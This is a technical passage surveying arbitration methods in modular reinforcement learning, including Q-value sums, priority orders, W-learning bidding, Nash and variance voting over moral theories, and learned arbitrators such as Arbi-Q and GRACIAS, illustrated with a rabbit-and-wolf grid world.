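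The modules also have to learn together. Sprague and Ballard, who developed the same method independently in 2003, pointed out that policies optimised separately may perform badly when an agent merges them. Their version, GM-Sarsa (GM stands for "greatest mass", or largest total), trains each module in the context of the whole task. A food module trained alone has learned the value of each step for a rabbit that always follows that module's choices, so it has the illusion of control even if it learned by Sarsa. Adding a module to a finished agent causes a similar problem, because the agent's choices change and the old modules' values become out of date. The modules may therefore need retraining whenever the set of modules changes, even though the arbitrator needs no training.

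Researchers have nevertheless found that the method works on tasks that don't meet all the conditions. Russell and Zimdars demonstrated it in two domains where the agent had to coordinate several behaviours. Simpkins and Isbell report that Sprague and Ballard found GM-Sarsa did better than a single learner on the rabbit's task. Rothkopf and Ballard replicated an experiment in which a simulated person walks along a pavement, picking up litter and avoiding obstacles, with one module for each of the three goals. They report that the model represents human performance very well. Kropotov's agent learned to play its simplified Doom reasonably well but not perfectly, and he suspected that some of its modules were too simple for their subtasks. If so, a different arbitration rule might not have helped.

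The sum also extends easily to new situations. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, an agent facing several identical obstacles uses one obstacle module once for each obstacle and adds the results. A rabbit could handle a second wolf in the same way, without a new module or rule. The sum might not be accurate, since the values came from a world with one wolf, but the designer can at least see how the agent will use those values.

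*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* compares summing the modules' values with a rule that judges each action by the lowest value any module gives it. The two rules can disagree. If one action is worth 2.0 to the food module and 0.1 to the wolf module, and another is worth 0.9 to each, the first has the higher sum (2.1 against 1.8) but the second has the higher minimum (0.9 against 0.1). The paper lists the designer's need to choose between such rules as a disadvantage of this approach, because the choice can greatly affect performance and is not guaranteed to be the best. Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum, but only when the modules' values are accurate and comparable.

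### When one module's numbers are ten times larger

In the earlier example of the rabbit at the western edge of the grid, the equal-weight sum selected East, the compromise between food and safety. Suppose the designer replaces the wolf module with another programmer's version, which uses the same rewards multiplied by ten.

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
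| Wolf module, multiplied by 10 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The rabbit now goes south, away from the food. Its food module can still affect the choice in principle, but that module's values for any two moves differ by at most 1.0, while the wolf module's values for East and South differ by 2.0.

A mismatch smaller than tenfold can also change the result. If the wolf module's values are multiplied by *k*, East scores 0.7 + 0.6*k* and South scores 0.8*k*, so South wins once *k* exceeds 3.5. If *k* is below 0.5, North wins and the rabbit heads for the food beside the wolf. In this state, the rabbit takes the compromise, East, only when *k* is between 0.5 and 3.5. In other states that range may be much narrower.

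Russell and Zimdars's result still holds after the change. South may well be the best move for an agent whose global reward is the new sum, because that sum counts a capture ten times as heavily. But the rabbit became more timid because of the other programmer's choice of units, not because the designer wanted it to, and nothing in the program would flag this as an error.

Simpkins and Isbell confirmed by experiment that the rabbit scores worse after a change of this kind. They also observe that, in the published applications of modular reinforcement learning, a single team wrote all the modules and gave them comparable rewards. Those applications include scheduling eye movements, controlling a robot, planning maintenance in the petroleum industry and planning interactive stories. The published results for the fixed sum therefore come from the conditions that suit it best.

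### Putting the modules in order

A designer can avoid having to put the modules' Q-values on a common scale by ranking the modules. If the wolf module always comes first, multiplying its Q-values by ten doesn't change what the agent does, because the arbitrator never compares them with the food module's.

A strict order has a different weakness, in that two Q-values are rarely exactly equal, so the modules below the top one almost never affect the choice. Designers usually soften the order by stating when each module applies, as with the rabbit's two-square threshold, or by setting a tolerance, so that the top module rules out bad actions and the next module chooses among the rest. With a tolerance of 0.3, the original wolf module accepts South, worth 0.8, and East, worth 0.6, but rejects North. The food module then picks East.

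The tolerance brings back the problem of units. After multiplication by ten, the wolf module's values for East and South differ by 2.0, far more than the tolerance of 0.3, so the module accepts only South. To set a tolerance, a designer has to know the scale of the module it applies to, but not how that scale compares with those of the other modules.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* transforms the subtasks so that the agent can add up their values and still respect priorities of this tolerant sort. Ordinary Q-decomposition can't do this, because a large enough gain for a minor goal can always outweigh a loss for a major one. One simple way to prevent that would be for the wolf module to give every unacceptable move an enormous negative value. No amount of food could then make up for it, and the agent would still choose among the acceptable moves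 by their ordinary totals.

The designer of a driverless car might use priorities for emergencies and penalty points for everything else. An emergency-braking module takes control whenever a collision is imminent. At other times, each of the remaining modules proposes a manoeuvre, a hand-written formula gives each proposal penalty points, and the car takes the one with the fewest. Suppose the formula gives 1 point for each second lost and 10 for each one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Staying behind a lorry loses 20 seconds and carries a risk of one in a million, which makes 30 points. Overtaking loses no time and carries a risk of five in a million, which makes 50, so the car stays behind the lorry. If the designer had set the collision penalty at 2 points instead of 10, the totals would be 22 and 10, and the car would overtake. (These figures are invented.) The modules' own reward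 scales don't affect the choice, because the same formula scores every proposal. Someone has to write down how many seconds a given risk is worth, and a passenger or regulator can read that figure and object to it.

Rodney Brooks built fixed priority into the wiring of his robots. In his *subsumption architecture* of 1986, each module is a simple machine with few internal states, and the modules run side by side without a central arbitrator. As Bryson describes it, a wire from one module can attach to another module's input or output and monitor, suppress or replace the signal there. A subsumption rabbit would have a wire from its wolf module to the line carrying the food module's commands to the legs. When the wolf came near, the wolf module would overwrite "north" with "south". The arbitration rule is the pattern of the wires, which were physical at first and later part of the software.

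Bryson attributes the appeal of this approach to a shortage of time. An agent in a rich environment has too many possible actions to search through while events unfold, so most decisions have to be made in advance. Evolution has done this for animals over billions of years, but a robot needs a designer to do it. Subsumption let designers put their knowledge directly into small programs that reacted quickly, and Bryson credits it with substantial advances in mobile robotics and virtual reality.

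### A fixed council in a robot swarm

Small robots still face severe limits on time and memory. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, simulated robots that collect pucks and bring them to a base while trying not to obstruct one another. They based the simulation on a real robot with 128 kilobytes of memory, and some other robots have only two. Each simulated robot has eight sensors, each with its own learner, whose only input is whether another robot is close in that direction. This gives 16 states in total, compared with 256 for a single learner that tracks all eight sensors. If the sensors could also detect which of eight ways a neighbour was heading, the modular robot would need 72 states and the single learner more than 43 million.

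When another robot comes too close, each learner recommends one of eight directions to the arbitrator, a fixed procedure that Shtossel and Kaminka call the council. The council gives each recommended direction a high score and neighbouring directions lower scores, following a bell-shaped curve. It adds up the scores, turns them into probabilities and draws a direction at random. If half the learners recommend one direction and half its opposite, the robot picks one of the two instead of standing still. Since learners submit only a direction, their reward scales can't distort the vote.

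Because the rule is only a few lines long, a reader can work out what it does. The published procedure measures angles in degrees and gives the bell curve a standard deviation of 2. A direction 45 degrees from a recommended one therefore scores almost zero, so the rule doesn't produce the intended compromise between similar directions. If the experiments used the same setting, the council effectively picked one learner at random, with equal chances for each, and followed its recommendation.

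The lottery gives little influence to the learner with the most relevant experience. A learner whose sensor is clear always recommends its own direction, so with one other robot nearby, seven of the eight tickets go to the seven clear directions. Only the eighth learner uses what it has learned. If it recommends one of the clear directions, that direction gets two tickets, and the robot goes that way a quarter of the time. A rule that gave more weight to learners with something in their path would make better use of their training, and a designer could write it in one line.

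Shtossel and Kaminka tested the council in three arenas with between 4 and 36 robots, running each setting 20 times. The robots learned for 12 simulated hours and then collected pucks for 20 minutes. When the base was in the middle, all the methods did about equally well with up to 12 robots, and a single learner with 256 states moved ahead in the densest crowds. When the base was in a corner, the council beat that learner in thinner crowds but fell back as the density rose. When there were two bases, the council stayed ahead of random choice but behind a conventional avoidance procedure. Shtossel and Kaminka believe that the second base made the modules' small states ambiguous and that the council's random draw then produced inconsistent behaviour.

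The conventional procedure steers the robot into the free space closest to its current heading and does not learn. It roughly matched the council in the first two arenas and beat it in the third, so a fully hand-written design did at least about as well as one with trained modules. The main experiments used a reward that estimated each robot's contribution to the swarm. When Shtossel and Kaminka replaced it with one based only on the robot's own time, the council performed as before but the 256-state learner did much worse, and they have no explanation for the difference. They did not compare the council with a learned arbitrator, but they plan to study learned arbitration.

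### When the behaviours multiply

A rabbit with two modules has one possible conflict, and a robot with 12 has 66 possible conflicts between pairs. More than two modules can also compete at once, and the right choice between two of them may depend on what a third is doing. Twelve modules can be active in 4,096 combinations, and each additional module doubles that number.

Bryson writes that the difficulty of programming the arbitration increases exponentially with the number and complexity of the modules. She gives this as one of two reasons why robots of Brooks's type stopped becoming more capable well before they approached the intelligence of animals. In a subsumption robot the priorities are spread across the wiring, so a programmer who adds a module has to work out which existing signals it should interrupt and which should interrupt it. Many researchers stopped relying on reactive modules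 alone and put a conventional planning program on top of them.

However, Bryson proposes collecting the priorities in one separate module and arranging them as a hierarchy, rather than having the agent learn its arbitration rule. She argues that a module can usually detect when it is *able* to act, but that determining when it *should* act takes wider information. Her example is a robot that patrols an office and passes through the same junction several times on each round. The junction looks the same every time, but the right turning depends on where the robot has been and where it needs to go next. The arbitrator can keep track of this for the steering module without needing the details of how that module steers.

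A hierarchy reduces the number of cases because modules compete only within their own group. Bryson describes an early version from Marvin Minsky's theory of the mind, in which a child's urge to play competes with its urge to eat, and the urges to play with blocks and with dolls compete only after play has won. If a designer sorts 12 modules into four groups of three, there are 6 pairs of groups to rank and 3 pairs of modules within each group, which makes 18 decisions instead of 66. The number of combinations falls from 4,096 to 48, with 16 among the groups and 8 within each group.

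The saving depends on finding groups whose options can be considered separately. If the rabbit first chooses between eating and safety, and only then considers particular moves, it will miss the step east that serves both goals. A designer can add an exception for such cases, but with enough exceptions the hierarchy becomes as tangled as the wiring it replaced. Bryson supports her proposal with designs she has built, including a robot that navigates and a model of how monkeys learn. These show that the method can produce working agents, but she doesn't measure how programming effort grows as modules are added, which is what the objection is about.

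Bryson's navigating robot also shows that a person writing a rule by hand can have a good deal to learn. The robot has 16 sides and continually estimates the distance from each to the nearest obstacle. To set its speed and direction, it discounts each distance according to whether that side faces forwards, sideways or backwards. Bryson reports that the developer learned these discounts "off-line", by adjusting and testing them. The robot needed no training, but someone had spent time finding values that worked and would have to do so again for a robot of a different shape.

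Bryson's other reason for the robots' stagnation is that an agent learns some things best from its own experience, such as the quirks of its body and the layout of its surroundings. She puts this learning inside the modules and keeps the priorities hand-written. In her model of monkeys, the agent learns which of several rules should take precedence, but she doesn't expect robots that act in real time to need this kind of learning. It takes too long even with a good deal of built-in guidance, and she wants any learning in such a robot to succeed reliably and on time.

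## Fixed rules with learned bids and votes

Bryson writes an order of priority for the modules. A designer can instead write only a rule for comparing their bids, such as "the highest bid wins", and let each module learn what to bid in each state. Anyone can still read the rule, but they can no longer tell from it which module will win, because that depends on what the modules learned while competing with one another.

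### Bidding the cost of being overruled

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed that each module should bid what it loses when the arbitrator follows another module. At every step, each module submits its preferred action with the bid it has stored for the current state, and the arbitrator carries out the action with the highest bid. Each losing module then compares the Q-value of the action it preferred with what it got instead, and moves its bid towards the difference:

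W_j(s) ← (1 − α)W_j(s) + α[Q_j(s, a_j) − (r_j + γ max_b Q_j(s′, b))]

Here W_j(s) is module *j*'s bid, a_j is its preferred action, and r_j and s′ are the reward and new state that followed the winner's action. The learning rate α shrinks with each update, so the bid settles at the average loss.

Suppose the food is two moves away, and a step towards it is worth 0.8 to the food module. If the wolf module turns the rabbit back, the food module receives −0.1 and is now three moves from the food, in a state worth 0.62. The move back is therefore worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.458 to the food module, which has lost about 0.34, and its bid moves towards 0.34. This calculation assumes that the module will control every later move (the illusion of control), so a module that loses ten contests in a row may lose far more than it bids.

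The winning module does not update its bid. It loses nothing while in control, so updates would lower its bid toward zero until another module outbid it, and control would change hands indefinitely.

At the western edge of the grid, the food module would lose 1.0 from a move south, and the wolf module would lose 0.8 from a move north. If the wolf module starts in control, the food module raises its bid towards 1.0 and takes over. The wolf module's bid then settles at 0.8, which is too low to win control back, so the rabbit goes north. The result is the same if the food module starts in control.

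With more modules, two agents with the same rule and the same Q-values can end up controlled by different modules, depending on which module starts in control. In a case adapted from Humphrys, the food module loses 3 when the wolf module chooses, the wolf module loses 9 when the mate module chooses, and there are no other losses. If the wolf module starts in control, the food module takes over with a bid of 3 and keeps control, because its choice causes no losses. If the mate module starts in control, the wolf module takes over with a bid of 9, which the food module's bid of 3 can't beat. Humphrys's proof sketch shows only that the contest ends, because each new leader must bid more than the last and the modules can cause one another only a finite number of different losses.

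In his later thesis, Humphrys argues that if every module can value every action, the arbitrator should skip the contest and choose the action whose worst loss is smallest. This rule finds the compromise that bidding missed:

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module's loss | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Wolf module's loss | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Worst loss | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Humphrys prefers comparing worst losses to adding up Q-values because a sum can sacrifice a module at a critical moment. In one of his examples, a module values two actions at 10 and 0, and six others value them at 3 and 5. The second action has the higher sum, 30 against 28, but a gap as large as 10 suggests that the first module may not get another chance. Comparing worst losses picks the first action, and each of the other six modules loses only 2. The rule can also make the opposite mistake, because it treats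 an action that ruins one module's prospects the same as an action that ruins three modules' prospects equally badly. Humphrys expects such cases to be rare, because different modules usually face their critical moments in different states.

### What happened in Humphrys's tests

Humphrys first tried bidding on a simulated creature much like the rabbit. It lives on a ten-by-ten grid and has 50 steps to carry four pieces of food to a nest, one at a time, while avoiding a predator. The modules for food, nest and predator have 39 states in total, compared with 1,800 for the whole creature. He also wrote four programs by hand, including one that ignored the predator and one that fled whenever the predator came into view. He compared the designs under five scoring schemes, each with a different penalty for meeting the predator.

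The bidding agents beat the best program under four of the five schemes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. With the lightest penalty, they scored 365 out of a possible 400, and the program scored 351. Some of that gain probably came from better searching. The food module had learned to move diagonally, which reveals more new squares than moving straight, whereas the programs searched at random. With the heaviest penalty, the bidding agent scored 2.61 and the program scored 2.39. The program would have scored 2.99 without its three encounters with the predator in 500 test runs. The bidding agent had no such encounters, but Humphrys tested it over only 200 runs.

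The learned bids also produced arrangements that nobody had planned. When the creature was carrying food near a predator, the nest module usually won control if the nest lay on a diagonal, but often lost otherwise. Humphrys traced this to the creature's sense of direction, which reported in-between angles as straight ones. Only a diagonal reading guaranteed a direct run home, so the nest module stood to lose more in that case if another module took control. The food module's bids fell below zero whenever the creature was carrying food, because that module couldn't sense the nest and did better when the nest module had control.

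The thesis repeats the comparison with the house robot, scoring each method by its global reward per 100 steps.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written order of priority | 8.6 |
| Learned bids, each module seeing its own part of the state | 13.4 |
| Learned switch, trained on the global reward | 13.6 |
| Learned bids, each module seeing the full state | 14.9 |
| Highest single Q-value wins | 15.3 |
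| Losses calculated afresh at each step | 18.2 |

The best method in the table doesn't learn its bids. The robot's modules share a set of actions, so each can calculate its loss by looking up its own Q-value for another module's choice. The eight modules settled each contest in 2.3 rounds on average. The results therefore support bidding the loss more than they support learning the bid from experience. A module needs to learn its bid only when it can't value the others' actions. Learning from a partial view also makes the bid less precise. A fire module that doesn't detect dirt must submit the same bid whether or not the dirt module opposes it.

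The comparison with the learned switch isn't entirely fair. For the bidding methods, Humphrys tuned the size of each module's reward with a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and mutates candidate solutions. The search tried 60 candidates over 30 generations and scored them by the global reward, so that reward shaped the bidding agents too, although their modules never received it. The switch had no such tuning and used five modules instead of eight.

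When an agent follows the highest single Q-value, a module can also win by overestimating. In *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Ring and Schaul have each module learn to predict its own error and subtract that from its value. A module that estimates 0.9 with a predicted error of 0.5 then scores 0.4, and loses to one that estimates 0.6 with a predicted error of 0.1. Using this method, two simple modules quickly solved a task that neither could solve alone. However, their modules all pursue the same reward, so the method identifies the most reliable module but doesn't determine whose goal should come first when modules have different goals.

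### Whether to put the bids on one scale

If the food module's rewards are ten times larger, its losses are too, so W-learning is not scale-invariant. Humphrys intended this, and used the size of a reward to make a module stronger or weaker without changing the behaviour it recommends. In the grid world, two of his tuned agents had almost the same rewards, except that the reward for shaking off the predator was 0.17 in one and 1.23 in the other. The predator module controlled 16 per cent of states in the first agent and 49 per cent in the second.

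He considered dividing each bid by the standard deviation of the module's Q-values in that state, but rejected this for two reasons. First, it would cancel any change in the size of the rewards, so the designer could not easily adjust a module's strength. Second, in a state with only two actions of different value, the better one is always exactly one standard deviation above the average, so a module would bid the same amount however much it stood to gain.

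Humphrys could adjust the rewards because he had written all the modules and had a score to tune them against. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) consider agents whose modules are ethical theories, which may have no common scale. Utilitarianism, in their simple version, counts the people harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent itself causes. Each theory has a *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it, and the credences sum to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its units.

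They reject choosing the deciding theory by lottery, with each theory's chance equal to its credence. If a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favoured a catastrophic action available at every step, the agent would have a 63 per cent chance of taking it within 1,000 steps.

### Votes paid for from a budget

In the first of their two methods, *Nash voting*, every theory receives the same budget for the whole episode. At each step, it casts a vote of any size for or against each action. The arbitrator multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Each vote reduces the theory's budget by the size of the vote. If a theory's votes exceed its remaining budget, they count only up to that amount.

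Giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence avoids a problem that Ecoffet and Lehman describe. If credence set the budget instead, and each vote used up the square of its size, splitting a theory could give it more influence. A theory with credence 0.6 could cast a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, which beats the 0.63 of a theory with credence 0.4. But if someone divided the weaker theory into two variants that agree about the case, each with credence 0.2, the two together could cast 0.89 and win. A designer could strengthen the wolf module in the same way by splitting it in two.

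In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network that learns to vote tactically, whereas W-learning calculates each bid by formula. Each network receives the state, the credences and its theory's remaining budget, and outputs the votes. The networks train against one another for 10 million steps, each rewarded only by its own theory. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no theory could do better by changing only its own voting.

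Their test case is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one person. Utilitarianism favours diverting it whenever X is more than one, and deontology favours doing nothing. The more people are in danger, the less credence utilitarianism should need to win. With Nash voting, however, the theory with the higher credence won whatever the value of X, because neither theory had a later decision to save its budget for and both spent all of it.

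The agent also failed to compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman added an option to push a large man in front of the trolley, and put a second person on the side track. Pushing the man harms the fewest people, but under deontology it is much worse than diverting the trolley. Diverting was therefore the natural compromise, but the agent never chose it, apart from minor glitches.

For example, suppose the rabbit faces a single decision in which the food module has a credence of 0.51, the wolf module has 0.49, and each has a budget of 1. The food module spends its whole budget on North, which scores 0.51. The wolf module can spend its budget for South, against North, or on a mixture of the two, but North always finishes 0.02 ahead. The food module therefore has no reason to settle for East.

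Uncertainty makes the voting less extreme. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with a single voting budget, without knowing how many people the second would endanger, the theories saved some of their votes if the first involved few people. When each network trained against opponents whose goals varied, the agent sometimes chose the compromise. But many of these runs were unstable, and Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once. For the unstable runs, they picked the result they judged most representative of the equilibrium. They also suggest that a theory could learn to create crises for its rivals to make them use up their budgets, but they did not test this.

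### Votes divided by their spread

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, *variance voting*, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from the theories' Q-values. With *k* actions, and μ_j(s) for the average of theory *j*'s Q-values in state *s*, its spread σ_j is given by

σ_j² = average over states of (1/k) Σ_a [Q_j(s, a) − μ_j(s)]²

The arbitrator then takes the action with the highest value of

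Σ_j C_j [Q_j(s, a) − μ_j(s)] / σ_j

where C_j is the theory's credence. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten multiplies its spread by ten as well, so the votes don't change. In their tests, the agent's choices were the same after deontology's numbers grew tenfold.

The formula also follows from Nash voting if each vote uses up its square from a budget, the sequence of states is fixed, and a theory's votes must be its Q-values, shifted and rescaled. Subtracting the average Q-value gives the votes that use the least budget, and dividing by the spread makes them as large as the budget allows.

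Variance voting addresses both of Humphrys's objections. The designer can make a theory stronger by raising its credence, and because the spread is an average over many states, a theory still casts larger votes when more is at stake. If the trolley problem is treated as a single decision, with X uniformly distributed between 1 and 10, utilitarianism's spread is about 2.6 and deontology's is 0.5. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley once X exceeds about 6.2. In the experiments, variance voting responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the two credences were fairly close.

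Ecoffet and Lehman use Sarsa to learn each theory's Q-values. In one variant, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. When they used Q-learning instead of Sarsa, the illusion of control often led the agent to tell the lie and then not push him, which saves nobody and is worse by deontology's standards than doing nothing.

Once the spreads have settled, variance voting is a weighted sum with positive weights, so it satisfies unanimity. It pays for this by breaking independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the rabbit at the edge of the grid, treated as a single decision with a weight of 1 for each module, the votes are as follows. In the lower half of the table the rabbit has a fourth move, West, worth 0 to the food module and −10 to the wolf module. (The totals use unrounded votes.)

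| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food module, three moves | 1.03 | 0.32 | −1.35 | |
| Wolf module, three moves | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 | |
| Total | −0.34 | 0.71 | −0.37 | |
| Food module, four moves | 1.31 | 0.63 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Wolf module, four moves | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | −1.73 |
| Total | 1.79 | 1.23 | −0.32 | −2.70 |

The rabbit switches from East to North, towards the wolf, because the danger in the west has stretched the wolf module's scale, even though the rabbit would never move west. The same stretching occurred when the designer rescaled the Q-values to run from 0 to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect when they gave the agent a "doomsday" option that was extremely bad under both theories. The agent never chose this option, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would previously have diverted the trolley.

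Averaging over states weakens this effect but extends it to every state. If one state in a hundred has the dangerous West and the rest resemble the three-move case, the wolf module's spread rises from 0.34 to 0.57. Its votes then shrink by about 40 per cent, even in states with no danger to the west. East still wins in the three-move case, but closer decisions could change.

The designer could delete any move that every module rates below some other move. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this fails as soon as one more module, however small its credence, favours the doomsday option. Nash voting was immune to that option. They speculate, without offering a proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence but not unanimity.

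Humphrys's comparison of worst losses also passes this test, because West is no module's favourite and so doesn't change the losses from the other moves. The rule can fail if a module does prefer West. If West were worth 2.0 to the food module and −5 to the wolf module, the food module would lose 1.0 by going north and 1.3 by going east. North would then have the smallest worst loss, and the rabbit would again switch from East to a move towards the wolf.

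Variance voting can also fail to settle on any behaviour, because the agent's choices determine which states it visits, and those states determine the spreads. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two theories of equal credence that favour different paths. Whichever path the agent takes, the states along it increase the spread of the theory that favours that path. That theory's votes shrink, the other theory wins, and the agent switches paths, after which the other theory's votes shrink in the same way. Choosing each path with equal probability would be stable, but their training method produces only agents that always make the same choice in a given state. They outline a method that might find the random policy but did not test it, and the spreads settled in their own experiments.

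## The case for learning the rule

Variance voting uses a formula to put the modules on a common scale, and once the spreads have settled, each module's multiplier stays the same in every state. Researchers who favour a learned rule doubt that a designer can get such multipliers right. Modules by different authors have unrelated reward scales, and a module's importance changes from state to state in ways nobody could list in advance.

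The argument about scales comes from software engineering. Simpkins and Isbell want to build reinforcement learning into a programming language so that programmers can reuse a wolf module from one project in another without changing it. If the arbitrator adds up Q-values, whoever writes the food module has to know how large the wolf module's rewards are. Gupta and colleagues add that experts find it hard to define even one suitable reward, and that matching rewards becomes harder as the number of modules grows.

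A designer could correct for unrelated scales without learning, by dividing each module's Q-values by a suitable constant. Importance that changes with the state is harder. Suppose the rabbit is at the western edge of the grid again, with the wolf beside the food, but a fence now separates the wolf from the rabbit and the food. North is now the best move. Neither module tracks fences, so both output the same Q-values with or without the fence, and any rule that uses only those values must choose the same move in both cases. An arbitrator that observes the fence could learn to give the wolf module less weight in this state. A designer could also write an exception for fences, but would have to anticipate them.

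Some static rules do vary a module's influence with the state. Simpkins describes one by Zhang, Song and Ballard that follows the module whose Q-values have the largest standard deviation across actions. At the edge of the grid, the standard deviation is 0.42 for the food module and 0.34 for the wolf module, so the rabbit goes north. If the wolf module's rewards are ten times larger, its standard deviation becomes 3.4 and the rabbit goes south. The rule therefore still requires the modules' rewards to be on matching scales, and it can't take account of the fence.

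### Learning which module to follow

Simpkins and Isbell's Arbi-Q treats arbitration as a second learning problem. The arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner, but its actions are "let the food module decide" and "let the wolf module decide". It keeps a Q-value for each module *m* in each state *s* and updates it by Sarsa:

Q_A(s, m) ← Q_A(s, m) + α[r + γQ_A(s′, m′) − Q_A(s, m)]

Here *r* is the global reward, and *m′* is the module that gets control in the next state. At each step, the arbitrator picks a module and the rabbit carries out that module's preferred action, apart from occasional random choices to explore. Every module then learns from the result, including those not in control.

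Simpkins works through the case in which the wolf is to the right of the rabbit and the food is beyond the wolf. The global reward is 0.5 for a step on which nothing happens and 0 for meeting the wolf. Following the food module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 over two steps, and following the wolf module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The arbitrator therefore follows the wolf module, and the rabbit moves left. When the arbitrator summed the modules' Q-values, multiplying the food module's rewards by ten made the rabbit walk into the wolf. The same change doesn't affect the choice here, because the calculation doesn't use the modules' Q-values.

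Simpkins and Isbell state that Arbi-Q inherits Sarsa's guarantee of reaching the best policy. That guarantee is doubtful while the modules are still changing. It is more secure if the designer trains the modules first and holds them constant while the arbitrator learns, which Simpkins and Isbell also allow.

### Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten

Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa, the equal-weight sum, in the rabbit's five-by-five world. They trained each agent once with matched rewards and once with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by ten. They paused training 100 times and ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes each time. They again scored each step by the global reward, with 1 for a meal.

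With the enlarged rewards, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score than before. Arbi-Q's score did not fall and ended up close to GM-Sarsa's score with matched rewards. Simpkins and Isbell present these results as learning curves and don't report how many training runs each curve represents.

The scoring separates a good rabbit from a mediocre one by only a small margin. A rabbit that never eats and never meets the wolf scores 0.5. If new food appears on a random square, the next meal is 3.3 moves away on average, so even with no wolf, a rabbit would score only about 0.65. One meal also offsets one capture.

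Arbi-Q is unaffected by the change because multiplying a module's rewards by ten doesn't change which action the module ranks highest, and the arbitrator uses only that action. The hand-written two-square rule would be unaffected for the same reason. Simpkins and Isbell report that Arbi-Q learned a very similar rule, following the wolf module when the wolf was close and the food module when the wolf was comfortably distant. They note that a person could write the arbitrator by hand, but they didn't test this. Their experiment supports selecting a module over adding up Q-values on different scales, but it doesn't show that the selection has to be learned. Learning did mean that the designer didn't have to choose a distance.

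Because Arbi-Q ignores the modules' Q-values, it also performed equally well when Simpkins and Isbell used Q-learning in place of Sarsa for both the modules and the arbitrator. The illusion of control inflates a module's Q-values, which ruins a rule that adds them up, but an arbitrator trained on the global reward learns how good each module's advice is in practice.

Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge several limits. They tested only a small world, chosen for comparison with earlier research, and stored values in tables instead of neural networks. Unless the arbitrator can ignore part of the state, its table is smaller than a single learner's only if the agent has more actions than modules. With four moves and four modules, the two tables would be the same size. Because Arbi-Q selects one module's preferred action, it can never take the step east that suits both of the rabbit's goals.

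### Learning how much weight to give each module

Gupta and colleagues designed GRACIAS to find such compromises. Its arbitrator observes the state and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each module. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values. The arbitrator then receives the global reward for that action, as if its choice of weights were itself an action.

There are infinitely many possible weights, so a table can't hold a value for each. Gupta and colleagues instead use deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains two neural networks together. The *actor* turns the state into weights, and the *critic* predicts the total global reward that will follow from using those weights in that state. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's prediction. A small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen action, and therefore the immediate reward, unchanged,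 but the critic's predictions are smoother and can still show how to adjust the weights.

Weights between 0 and 1 are enough to correct any mismatch of scale, since only their ratio affects the choice. Finding suitable weights becomes harder as the mismatch grows. When the scales match, two weights drawn at random would send a rabbit at the edge of the grid east about 61 per cent of the time. Multiplying the wolf module's values by ten reduces this to 15 per cent, and multiplying them by a thousand reduces it to 0.15 per cent. An arbitrator that explores by adding random noise to its weights, as GRACIAS does, might take a very long time to find weights that send the rabbit east.

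Both older designs are special cases of GRACIAS. Equal weights give the plain sum, and a weight of 1 for one module and 0 for the rest gives Arbi-Q's choice. With the same modules, the best rule GRACIAS can represent is therefore at least as good as the best rule of either older design. But training has to find that rule among many more possibilities, and may not succeed.

Gupta and colleagues used Q-learning for the modules in GRACIAS, even though Sarsa avoids the illusion of control. They chose it because deep learning methods often train repeatedly on stored experiences, which is difficult with Sarsa because its updates depend on what the agent would do now. Q-learning's estimates also settle on the same values whatever the arbitrator does, which gives the arbitrator something stable to learn from. They expected the arbitrator to compensate for Q-learning's inflated estimates by adjusting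 the weights.

### Learning at two speeds

The arbitrator and the modules keep adjusting to one another, so early results can be misleading. If the rabbit gets caught because of the arbitrator's weights while the wolf module's values are still nearly random, the same weights might work well a day later.

One remedy would be to pause the arbitrator after every change and train the modules until their values settle. Gupta and colleagues get a similar effect without pausing by giving the modules a higher learning rate than the arbitrator. The arbitrator then changes so slowly that the modules' values stay close to settled.

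Mathematically, the learning rates must meet three conditions. The arbitrator's rates and the modules' rates must each add up to infinity over time, so that learning can move the parameters as far as needed. The squares of each must have a finite sum, so that random errors eventually die away. The arbitrator's rate divided by the modules' rate must also shrink towards zero. Rates of 1/*t* for the arbitrator and 1/*t*^0.6 for the modules, where *t* counts the updates, meet all three conditions. After 10,000 updates, the modules would be learning about 40 times as fast as the arbitrator, and after a million, about 250 times as fast.

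Under these and some standard technical conditions, the whole agent settles at a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes to the arbitrator can't improve, though a much better policy may exist. Russell and Zimdars's result for the equal-weight sum guarantees the best policy overall, but it requires matched scales and modules that observe everything relevant. Gupta and colleagues wrote their proof for modules that store values in tables, but they expect it to extend to neural networks, which they used in their experiments.

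### Tests in the rabbit world, Racetrack and Qbert

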